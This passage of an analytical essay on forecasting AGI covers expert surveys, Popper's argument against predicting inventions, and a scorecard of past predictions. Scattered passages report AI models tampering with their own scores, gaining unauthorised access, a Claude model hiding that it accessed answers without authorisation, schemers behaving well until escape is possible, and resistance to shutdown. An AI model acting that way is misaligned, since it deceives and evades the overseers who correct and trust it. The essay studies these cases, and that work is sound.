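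Alexander's figure of three to five years is not well supported, but his main conclusion does not depend on it. Even the more cautious estimate gives a substantial chance that AGI will arrive by the mid-2030s.

### Whether experts think present methods are enough

In a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The survey appeared in a March 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), cited in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. The panel of experts behind the report thought that current systems were poor at long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked a human-like memory for events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

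The result is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* points out that 67% of the respondents were academics and only 19% worked for companies, which build the most advanced models. Respondents could also choose which subjects to answer questions about. AAAI (2025) reports that only 31% of them answered the questions on AI with physical bodies, and warns that this may have biased those results. The results on AGI could be biased in the same way.

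The question's wording also means that the 76% does not tell us how many researchers expect a new paradigm. A researcher who expects AGI to be an LLM with a better memory and one who expects it to have nothing in common with LLMs could both answer that scaling will not be enough. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly leaves open whether the later step from AGI to superintelligence will need a new paradigm or only more scaling. For the scaling route, it suggests that the central question may be whether developers can keep scaling up for long enough.

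Opinion among company leaders has since moved the other way. If Brockman and Huang were right in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, present methods were enough to build it. But both lead companies that profit from such claims, so test results are more informative. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI in unfamiliar environments without instructions, and it has to work out the goal and the rules itself. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software, and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next.

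This is strong evidence against the view that LLMs cannot plan in situations they have not seen before. It also shows that changing the software around a model can sometimes fix a weakness in memory, without a new paradigm. But remembering what happened earlier in a puzzle is far short of learning a job over several years. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train do well on new tasks, especially long, multi-step ones. If they still fail at these after such a large increase in computing, the case for a new paradigm will be much stronger.

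Experts have not been especially good at predicting the method. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing multiple choices. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%. Artificial neural networks (39.6%), faster hardware (37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%) have driven most of the progress since then, but fewer respondents chose them. Nobody can properly judge these answers until people agree that AGI exists, but they give little support to the idea that AGI's architecture is easier to predict than its date.

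Answers also varied with the respondents' backgrounds. At a conference on AGI, 46% of respondents chose whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. Among 100 of the most cited AI researchers, nobody who replied chose it.

### Planning for more than one paradigm

Someone who wants to avoid forecasting the date can reply that plans do not require a single prediction. Researchers can work out what AGI would be like if people built it from LLMs and, separately, if they based it on the brain's main algorithms. Each conclusion then applies to that kind of AGI no matter when it arrives. Sarma and colleagues give governments similar advice, since governments already prepare for wars and terrorist attacks without agreeing on how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues also suggest deciding in advance what evidence should change the plan, such as AI systems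 doing more than half of AI research by themselves.

This is a good reply, but it has a limit. If Anna and Ben each divided a research budget in proportion to their probabilities, Anna would spend 71% on the safety of LLM-based AGI and Ben 39%, so both would fund work on LLMs and on alternatives. Disagreement about dates is a bigger problem when an action helps in one case and does harm in another, because splitting the budget does not solve that. This was Karnofsky's original difficulty.

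Planners also need to be able to describe the paradigms they plan for. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 32.5% of respondents thought that methods "currently completely unknown" might be among the most important. For an unknown paradigm, planners can use only claims that hold for almost any design, such as the claim about world models.

Researchers may also be unable to wait and see which paradigm wins. If a new one takes a decade to mature, they will have time to study it and change their plans. But Byrnes expects no more than about two years between a new paradigm's first impressive results and superintelligence. If he is right, work on its safety would have to begin before anyone knew the paradigm would succeed.

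## Whether undated claims can be known or tested

Anyone who prepares for a new paradigm has to know something about an invention that does not exist yet. The philosopher Karl Popper thought such knowledge was logically impossible. Even if he was wrong, a claim with no date may be impossible to test.

### Predicting an invention

Popper's targets were Marxists and others who believed that scientific laws let them foretell history. In 1957 he announced that he had refuted them "for strictly logical reasons". *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his argument:

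1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper defended that step by arguing that anyone who could predict a future discovery would already know it, so it would no longer be a future discovery.

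The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with an example that he credited to Popper. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so invents the wheel, so its invention is no longer something to predict. MacIntyre limited the argument to radically new ideas. It doesn't cover flying machines, which people imagined long before they could build any, by combining the idea of a bird with the idea of a machine.

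If AGI needs a fundamentally new idea, nobody can describe its design today. Byrnes, for example, can say that brain-like AGI will use a fairly simple learning algorithm, but he can't write the algorithm down because nobody has discovered it yet.

Whether AGI needs such an idea is a separate question that logic can't answer. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only because he defines future knowledge as knowledge that people will have later and do not have now. The article compares him to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. That is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that big surprises are likely, because there have been many in the past. But if present methods turn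 out to be enough for AGI, most of the relevant ideas already exist and Popper's argument hardly applies.

MacIntyre tried to give the conclusion stronger support with a theorem of the logician Alonzo Church, which implies that no program can sort every statement of number theory into those that have a proof and those that don't. MacIntyre inferred that no program could predict even some of the proofs that mathematicians would find in the next ten years. This inference is too strong, because a program can fail on most statements and still be right about some. It could, for instance, find the proofs itself, though it would then be making the discoveries as well as predicting them, as Popper would have expected.

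### What a constraint can tell us

The usual reply to Popper is that people can know constraints on a design without knowing the design, as exploratory engineers do when they reason from physical law. MacIntyre's Stone Age speaker could have said that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads, and that a heavy enough load would still sink into mud. Mises Wire mentions people who foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to make a set.

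This reply works best for claims that say little. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, argues that much of what people will know later cannot be known now. He also argues that the more detailed a claim is, the less sure of it we can be. Someone who judges a tree to be about 25 feet tall can be quite sure that it is within five feet of that height, and completely sure that it is between an inch and a hundred yards tall. Similarly, we can be confident that future science will predict and control nature better than ours does, but not about how it will do so.

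Claims about AGI face the same trade-off. "It will have a world model" is fairly secure but rules out little. "It will scheme against its developers unless they use techniques that nobody has invented" would be far more useful to know, but whether it is true depends on many more details of the design. So constraints meet Popper's objection, but they leave out most of what safety researchers want to know.

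Deriving a constraint also requires a theory. *Ways to think about AGI* illustrates this with the Apollo programme, whose engineers understood gravity and rockets. Given the rocket's weight, thrust and fuel, Isaac Newton could in principle have worked out whether it would reach the Moon. Nobody has a comparable theory of general intelligence, so the essay likens many discussions of AGI to theologians' attempts to deduce the nature of God from first principles. This criticism is reasonable for arguments that define AGI as vastly intelligent and impossible to contain and then conclude that it would be dangerous, but it is unfair to the world-model theorem, which states its assumptions and has a proof that anyone can check.

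It can be hard to tell that a general claim is correct. The chemist Frederick Soddy speculated about atomic bombs without knowing how one would work. Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, replied that there was very probably no appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap. Soddy was right, but readers at the time had little way of knowing it.

People's decisions also make AGI hard to predict. *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a study outline of MacIntyre's book, lists them among four sources of unpredictability, along with new concepts, the game-like character of social life and pure chance. The first AGI will depend on choices that its builders haven't made yet, and predictions can influence those choices. If researchers warn that AGI will seek reward, and developers change their training methods in response, the prediction may turn out false.

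### Foreseeing what a greater intelligence will do

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that even if people knew the design, they could not foresee what a mind much more intelligent than theirs would do. In a 1993 essay, he described the creation of such a mind as a point beyond which our old models of the world stop working, but wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought people could roughly date the arrival but not foresee the aftermath, which is almost the reverse of Yudkowsky and Soares's position.

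Yudkowsky replied in blog posts from 2008, using the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A spectator who could predict every one of Kasparov's moves could play as well as Kasparov. Ordinary spectators can't do this, but they can still predict that he will beat an amateur. Yudkowsky also imagined a machine that chose its moves at random, using a spectator's own probabilities for Kasparov's next move. The spectator would be as uncertain about each of the machine's moves as about Kasparov's, but the machine would play much worse. If it made a losing blunder on one move in ten, it would have only about a 1.5% chance of getting through 40 moves without a blunder. So a spectator who calls Kasparov a strong player is predicting something about where his moves will lead, even if the spectator can't predict the moves.

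The prediction depends on knowing three other things:

- *What counts as winning.* The rules of chess settle this.
- *That the player wants to win.* If Kasparov is letting a child beat him, his skill makes a loss more certain.
- *That the position allows a win.* At noughts and crosses, no intelligence could do better than draw against a careful opponent.

For this kind of prediction, the hardest thing to know about an AGI is what it will aim at. Yudkowsky gave the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He couldn't predict the turns, but he could predict that they would reach the airport, because he knew where the friend meant to go. A passenger who doesn't know the destination learns very little from the driver's skill about where the car will end up. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI aims at a certain outcome, which would not happen otherwise. If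 the AI achieves half of what it aims at, the outcome's probability is 10%. If it achieves 99%, the probability rises only to about 20%, and even perfect ability couldn't raise it above 20%.

Omohundro's drives are meant to avoid this problem, since an AI would need resources whatever its goals. But as Thorstad argued, how far it would go to get them depends on what else it values, so predicting its behavior still requires some knowledge of its aims.

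Real conflicts are also messier than chess. MacIntyre described a negotiation between an employer, a trade union and a government. Some of the union's leaders are about to retire and may want jobs with the employer, and one of the officials may stand for election in a district where the union vote matters. Each of them is playing several games at once. They also gain by misleading one another, so MacIntyre concluded that we are more likely to be able to predict what the eventual losers will do. This supports Vinge's view about methods. Someone who knew an AI's aims might foresee that it would achieve them and still have no idea how.

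### Claims without a deadline

In *Superforecasting* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner call a forecast without a time frame "absurd". One of their examples is a 2010 open letter warning Ben Bernanke, then head of the US Federal Reserve, that its bond purchases risked inflation. The letter gave no date, so after several years of low inflation its signatories could still say they had not been wrong.

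Some Marxists defended undated predictions on principle. According to Jordan's *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963), the Soviet theorist Nikolai Bukharin held that social science could predict the direction of events but not their timing, because it did not know the speed of social processes. He also had no doubt that later events had fully confirmed Marxist predictions. His argument is uncomfortably close to the case for describing AGI without dating it. Because he set no date for capitalism's fall, its survival could never count against his prediction.

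"Capitalism will fall" has no date, so no amount of waiting can refute it. "Every AGI will protect itself" has no date either, but a single counterexample would refute it, so it meets Popper's own standard that some possible observation must contradict a scientific claim. A claim about *most* AGIs is harder to refute, because its defenders can treat a counterexample as one of the exceptions.

Both have the practical problem that nobody can observe an AGI until one exists, and people may then disagree about whether one exists. Anyone who agrees with Brockman and Huang that AGI arrived in September 2026 has to count the behaviour of GPT-6 Astra as evidence about what AGI is like, but anyone who disagrees can keep waiting for a system they accept as AGI.

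A dispute about Yudkowsky shows what happens when people try to settle undated claims afterwards. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) criticised him for talking as if he had a record of successful forecasts. Yudkowsky had scorned Metaculus, whose forecasters moved a forecast date much earlier after DeepMind released Gato, a single model that could both play games and use language. Kokotajlo replied that Yudkowsky had never claimed a great forecasting record and would have to be "pretty delusional" to do so, since he barely had a record. Jotto999 accepted the correction and changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo also thought Yudkowsky was right about Metaculus, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published.

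Commenters then tried to judge who had been right in an old debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Christiano gave Yudkowsky credit for expecting general methods to beat engineering for particular domains. But he thought the idea that nine people might take over the world with AI looked even less plausible now that AI projects cost billions. Another commenter, habryka, answered that teams of about ten still often outperformed huge ones. Ten months later the published credits for GPT-4 listed almost 300 people, and habryka conceded that this was evidence against him. Zack M. Davis warned that after an event, people can easily argue that their own view made it less surprising, even if they hadn't predicted it.

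### Replacing the date with a condition

One of Hanson's claims was easier to judge. He had expected AIs able to use CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, to be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Davis pointed out that large language models seem clearly to refute this. Hanson's claim had no date, but it could still be proved wrong because it was about which kind of AI would come first.

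Many claims about AGI can take a similar form: when systems can do X, they will show Y. Take "sufficiently advanced AI will resist being shut down". As it stands, a defender can answer any failure by saying that the AI was not advanced enough. Here is a version that could fail, with invented numbers:

> Testers give 100 software tasks, each of which takes a human expert eight hours, to the first ten models, from at least three companies, that succeed in 80% of attempts at such tasks. Halfway through each one, they tell the model that its computer is about to shut down and that it must allow this. At least six of the ten will interfere with the shutdown in more than 20 tasks.

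If only five models do so, the claim is false. The eight-hour threshold replaces "sufficiently advanced". The instruction to allow the shutdown makes it harder to blame the result on a misunderstanding. Testers would have to fix the instruction's exact wording beforehand, since wording made a large difference in Palisade Research's experiments. A follower of Omohundro might think 20% is too high, but would have to name another figure before the test.

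If the prediction failed, that would show that models at this level mostly accept being shut down. It would not prove that AGI will, but anyone who had agreed that the threshold was high enough would have to become less confident that AGI will resist. A successful prediction would also be ambiguous, because the models might only be imitating human stories.

Conditional claims also avoid a weakness of dated forecasts, which can depend partly on how interested researchers will be in building a system. David Johnston, one of the forecasters on the Metaculus question about a single system that plays games and uses language, had put the date at 2034, when the site's forecast was 2042. His main doubt was whether anyone would try to combine these abilities, and after Gato he moved his date to 2026. A conditional claim requires no prediction of when, or whether, anyone will build the system, but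 it can't be tested if nobody does.

### Why rival theories can agree until late

Even well-stated predictions can't separate two theories that predict the same things. If *A* and *B* are theories and *E* is some new evidence, then

odds of *A* against *B* after *E* = odds before × Pr(*E* | *A*) / Pr(*E* | *B*).

When the evidence is equally probable under both theories, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how much such evidence we collect.

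In 2021, Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology. Yudkowsky summarised his own view as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and Christiano's as smooth growth all the way to the end. They struggled to find anything to bet on because both would forecast the next few years mainly by extending present trends.

They did find one question, whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least 16% and Christiano less than 4%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025. By the formula, this should multiply the odds in Yudkowsky's favour by at least four. But the formula is for comparing theories, and neither man had derived his figure from a theory of how AGI would arrive. Christiano said the question tested different parts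 of his model. The result is better evidence about who understood automated mathematics than about whether the world will change suddenly.

Evidence also builds up slowly when two people disagree about unlikely events and the events don't happen. Christiano imagined eight separate questions on which he said 4% and Yudkowsky said 12%. If none of the events occurred, the odds in Christiano's favour would only double, since (0.96/0.88)⁸ is about 2. Christiano thought that having no bearing on any nearer question counted against a view of AGI. This does give outsiders less reason to trust the view, but the view could still be true.

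The theory of scheming implies a lack of early evidence, because a schemer should behave well until it believes it could succeed. Researchers could try to expose one by changing its beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did with reward-seeking, which would mean convincing the model that it had a real chance to escape. But if the model recognises the test, it will behave well whether or not it is scheming.

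## How past property claims have turned out

Nobody can yet check a claim about AGI against a system that everyone accepts as AGI. But people have predicted what intelligent machines would be like since 1950, and the AI systems of December 2026 provide a partial test of their predictions. Even if these systems fall short of AGI, they can hold a conversation, write software and prove hard theorems, which no machine could do when most of the predictions appeared.

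### How to score an old prediction

It is easy to be unfair to old predictions, or too kind to them. Armstrong and colleagues warn that past events look inevitable afterwards, and that people unconsciously edit their memories until they remember having been right. Four rules reduce these problems:

1. *Use the words as written.* The author's later explanations of what the words meant don't count.
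2. *Judge the argument by what people knew at the time.* A bad argument can reach a true conclusion by luck, and a good one can fail.
3. *Keep tested claims apart from untested ones.* A claim about superintelligence isn't right just because nothing has refuted it yet.
4. *Don't choose claims because they came true.*

A suggestion Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made in 1961 shows why the last rule matters. He suggested that good machines for recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new design, in which no single component has a simple function that anyone could describe. Muehlhauser quotes the passage, and it fits today's neural networks closely. But anyone who added it to a list of old predictions now would be choosing it because it fits, which would make the record look more accurate than it was.

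A fairer list, though still not a random sample, consists of claims that were well known before language models could do much, namely those of Turing, the Dartmouth group, Dreyfus, Hanson and Yudkowsky, Bostrom, and Drexler. A predictor's fame can also distort the scoring, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that the prediction came from someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, and checking whether it still looks as good.

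### Getting predictions out of philosophy

Some famous arguments about AI seem to contain no predictions. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the intuition behind each of these arguments and turned it into the most reasonable claim that an observation could contradict. For instance, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine could equal a human mind. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a "Gödel sentence", which is true but cannot be proved within the system, and Lucas thought people could see its truth when a machine could not. His argument sets no limit on what a machine can do, so nobody can test it directly. Armstrong and colleagues drew from it the weaker prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs.

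The limit Lucas described hasn't been an obvious obstacle so far. His argument assumes that a computer program behaves like a formal system that contains every consequence of its axioms. A language model behaves more like a person, in that it sometimes contradicts itself and carries on.

John Searle's "Chinese room" (1980) was harder to convert. Searle imagined being locked in a room and answering messages in Chinese by following written instructions. The answers would be as good as a Chinese speaker's, though Searle understood no Chinese, and he concluded that a computer following the same instructions would understand nothing either. From the intuitions around this story, Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions:

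- Philosophical progress on the gap between handling symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
- The dominant approach of the time, which manipulated labelled symbols by logical rules, will not succeed.
- A project that builds an AI from brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the mind's functions on a standard computer.

In 2014 they judged the first two correct and the third too early to call. The decline of rule-based AI supports the prediction about symbols, but it is poor evidence that philosophy helped, since data and computing power contributed far more to the systems that replaced it. The prediction about components is wrong if "components" means hardware, because today's AI runs on digital chips, but arguably right if artificial neural networks count as brain-like. Extracting predictions from a philosophical text can make it testable,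 but the person doing it also chooses the test, and the original author may not accept the result.

### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing asked how anyone could write a program that converses like a person. He guessed that it would need about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, and at that rate the job would take sixty people fifty years (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 billion).

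Turing therefore suggested writing a much simpler program that could learn, like a child's mind, and then educating it with rewards, punishments and instructions. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. He also expected the teacher would often know very little about what was happening inside the machine.

Today's language models fit Turing's description well. They start with random parameters and get nearly all their knowledge from training, part of which uses rewards, and their developers understand only some of what happens inside them. His comparison with a child fits less well, because a model first learns to predict more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, and only later gets anything like lessons from a teacher. Turing was still right that machines would learn most of what they know, and he based this on an estimate of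 how much work it would take to program them by hand.

### The Dartmouth proposal and its critic

Claude Shannon, Marvin Minsky and two others proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, as a two-month study by ten people. They conjectured that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They hoped for a significant advance toward at least one of several goals: getting machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves.

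This looked reasonable in 1955. The authors had long experience of breaking hard problems into simple models and refining them. Computers already did calculations that people considered highly skilled, and nobody had strong evidence that understanding English would be much harder. But there were some warning signs. Nathaniel Rochester, one of the authors, had designed the IBM 701, which had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. Anyone who expected intelligence from such machines had to assume that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

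Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, attacked the field in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He described a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, then unexpected difficulty, then disappointment, and expected it to continue. He also argued that computers could not handle the ambiguity of human language, and that people use context and unconscious processes to recognise things.

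Armstrong and colleagues consider much of Dreyfus's report astonishingly perceptive for its time, and Muehlhauser, who expected to find it weak, came to a similar view after reading it. By any reasonable standard, people in 1965 should have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus, but they would then have been wrong about the next few decades. The paper by Armstrong and colleagues concludes that the experts should have been less certain, but not that outsiders deserve more trust, since most outsiders are wrong.

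Dreyfus also went too far. He wrote that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think of "non-digital automata". Muehlhauser points out that when Dreyfus said "digital computer", he often meant one programmed with the methods of the time, and there is evidence for this in the 1965 report itself. But the remark about non-digital machines is hard to read that way, and taken as written it was wrong.

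The comparison also looks different now than it did in 2014, when Armstrong and colleagues wrote that machines had still not completed any of the Dartmouth tasks. Language models now write fluently, have helped to prove new mathematical results, and speed up research on their own successors. The Dartmouth group was right that machines could do such things, though the methods of the time were inadequate, as Dreyfus had argued.

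The conjecture about precise description did worse as a guide to method. Nobody has described exactly how a person understands a sentence. Engineers instead describe a way of learning, and training produces the rest. Nobody could have written down a trained network's billions of parameters, and few people can learn anything from reading them, though one could still call them a precise description.

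### Insights, content and brain emulations

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to build better tools and keeps the improvements secret until it can dominate most industries.

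The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing, email and linked documents. Yet the tools did not make the team dramatically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped much, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that human brains, unlike Engelbart, did take over the world. He thought the difference was how strongly each improvement helped produce the next.

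Yudkowsky and Hanson were both partly right about what AI would need. As Yudkowsky expected, a few general ideas worked better than separate programs for separate subjects, and models that learn from ordinary text outperformed CYC, the database Hanson favoured. But those ideas achieve little without an enormous amount of accumulated human writing and many small refinements by large teams. Hanson also listed information leaks among the things that keep competitors close, and several companies have stayed within months of one another.

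The UberTool question is still open. AI now speeds up research at Anthropic, so tools are helping to improve tools, but Anthropic also sells its models to the public. No company has yet pulled far ahead of all the others by using its tools to improve its tools.

Hanson also thought the first human-level machines would probably be whole brain emulations. Armstrong and colleagues thought the predictions about emulation were among the few to argue convincingly that hard work would be enough, without a new insight. In 2024 scientists published a full wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, so language models will very probably reach human level first. The case for emulation was mostly that it could work, which gave little reason to expect it to work before other approaches.

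### Bostrom on routes and values

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compared several routes to an intellect far beyond human level: AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement, links between brains and computers, and better networks of people and machines. He thought AI would most likely get there first, though emulation had a chance. This fits events so far, since none of the other routes has produced anything comparable to current language models. The prediction can't be settled yet, because people do not agree that superintelligence exists.

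His claim that it would be hard to give a machine human values is more complicated. Programming languages have no term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it using basic operations on a computer's memory. A slightly wrong definition could be disastrous. For example, an AI told to make people happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Waiting until the AI was clever enough to learn what people value would also be risky, because by then it might be able to resist having its goals changed.

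Language models seem to have learned much of this without any such definition. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, concluded that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, should now expect alignment to be easier than it had thought. He separated two problems:

1. *Specifying values*: producing a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
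2. *Motivation*: getting an AI to care about what the function rates highly.

MIRI had often said that it would be hard to get an AI to do what people mean, and hard to specify a function that rates outcomes by human values. In a 2017 talk, Soares told the story of Mickey Mouse, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded room, and called it "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. But GPT-4 usually did what people meant, and it could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones in plain language. Barnett suggested that people could soon ask such a model to rate outcomes and use its answers as the function. He did not claim that MIRI thought an AI would fail to understand human values.

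The usual reply is that motivation was always the main difficulty. A 2017 MIRI research agenda draws an analogy to evolution, noting that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't therefore object to contraception. Bostrom made the same distinction in 2014, when he wrote that an AI told to make people happy might implant electrodes in their brains even if it understood that its programmers hadn't meant this.

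Barnett has the stronger argument about the history. His evidence includes a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky praised someone for saying that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Rob Bensinger of MIRI has since acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected language ability at the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Its early arrival also makes Bostrom's dilemma less severe, because developers now have systems that understand human values fairly well but are not yet powerful enough to resist retraining reliably.

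But the reply is right that understanding isn't enough. Whether o3 kept its promise depended heavily on what it had learned about its grader, and a better understanding of promises would not explain that.

It is also unclear whether a function that matches an average person's judgement would be good enough. Barnett considers a higher standard unreasonable and inconsistent with what MIRI used to ask for. He may be right about what MIRI asked for, but how accurate the function must be depends on how hard another system is searching for mistakes to exploit, and some models already exploit the programs that grade them. So getting human values into a machine in a usable form proved easier than many people expected, but Bostrom's worry about motivation remains open.

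### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, who had coined the term "exploratory engineering", instead expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some would develop new services, so AI could speed up its own progress without any single system improving itself. He argued that together the services could do everything people wanted from AGI, and that a unified agent with goals of its own would offer "no compelling value" beyond this.

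Drexler's argument was reasonable in 2019, when most useful AI systems did one thing each. Since then, general models have replaced many of the specialised ones, and a single model can translate, write code and discuss a contract. Companies also sell AI agents that work towards a goal for hours, because customers find them valuable. Drexler's description of AI research has held up better. AI speeds up AI development by doing many separate tasks, mostly under human direction, which is close to what he described.

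It is harder to say whether today's agents are the kind Drexler thought unnecessary. They can choose their own steps, but people usually give them a task and an end point, so he could count them as services. His report also mixed prediction with advice. Even if everybody built unified agents, that would not disprove a claim that people *could* do without them.

### The results so far

| Who | Claim | Case at the time | Result by December 2026 |
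|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Intelligent machines will learn most of what they know | Strong | Right |
| Dartmouth group | Precise descriptions of intelligence will let machines simulate it | Looked strong | Mostly wrong about the method |
| Dreyfus | The AI methods of 1965 can't cope with ambiguity and context | Good, but from an outsider | Right |
| Dreyfus | Intelligent machines will have to be non-digital | Weak | Wrong |
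| Hanson | Many small insights and accumulated content matter most | Good | Partly right |
| Yudkowsky | A few general insights matter most | Fair | Partly right |
| Hanson | Brain emulations will come first | Good | Probably wrong |
| Bostrom | AI is the likeliest route to superintelligence | Good | Right so far |
| Bostrom | It will be hard to give a machine human values | Good | Easier to convey than expected, but motivation is unsettled |
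| Drexler | Limited services will make unified agents unnecessary | Fair | Partly right |

Of the ten claims, three were right or are right so far, three were wrong or probably wrong, and four have mixed results. How well a claim was argued only roughly predicted how it turned out.

### What researchers expected of AI in 2043

Surveys avoid some of the problem of picking famous names. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Between 649 and 667 people answered for each trait. These are five of the eleven:

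| Trait | Answers in 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finds unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82.3% said likely or very likely | Present, for example in models that tamper with their own scores |
| Can talk like a human expert on most topics | 81.4% said likely or very likely | Present |
| Frequently surprises people by its behaviour | 69.1% said likely or very likely | Probably present, depending on what counts as frequent |
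| Can be trusted to explain its actions accurately | Median: about an even chance | Not established |
| Takes actions to attain power | Median: less than an even chance | Present in limited forms, such as gaining unauthorised access |

"Takes actions to attain power" was the only one of the eleven traits with a median below an even chance. Whether it has already appeared depends on how much power an action must aim for to count. There is a stronger case for doubting AI systems' explanations of themselves. The Claude model that accessed the correct answers without authorisation disguised the fact. On a separate question about 2028, only 20% of 912 respondents gave better than even odds that users could know the true reasons for a typical advanced system's choices.

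The researchers deserve only modest credit for predicting the three traits they were most confident about. The question was about "at least some" systems, so one example was enough, and GPT-4 already showed signs of all three when the survey took place. A trait missing today can't count as a failed prediction yet, since there are seventeen years left.

### Compared with the record on dates

By 2012, 15 of the 95 dated predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied had passed their deadline, and all 15 had failed. The property claims in the table did much better, with three successes out of ten, but the comparison is unfair to the date forecasters because a forecast of AGI's date can only be proved wrong until AGI arrives, whereas present systems can already support a property claim. Kurzweil's predictions about computers in 2009 could be checked without AGI, and their 42% success rate is about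 as good as the record in the table.

Property claims are also often easier to get right by luck. Someone who guesses between two routes to AGI will be right half the time, while a date picked at random from the coming century has at most a 10% chance of being within five years of the true date. And a different judge might divide the ten claims differently or be stricter about "partly right".

It is a little fairer to compare the same people's predictions about what machines would be like with their predictions about timing. Turing was right that machines would learn. He also expected that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner 30% of the time after five minutes of conversation, but programs did this convincingly only in the 2020s. The Dartmouth group was wrong about both the method and the pace.

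The researchers in the 2023 survey predicted several traits well, but their combined forecast gave AI only an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis after three years. That proof may not count as the event they forecast, because the survey specified no further human input and Alpöge guided Claude's approach.

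Forecast dates have also been less stable. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, but in a 2019 survey that date was 2034. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, people who named a year for each probability expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 17 years, while people who gave a probability for each year expected it in 34 years.

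The same series of surveys also asked what would happen after such machines existed, and those answers hardly changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty. Researchers may understand the consequences of such machines better than their timing, or they may have seen nothing in those seven years that was relevant to the question.
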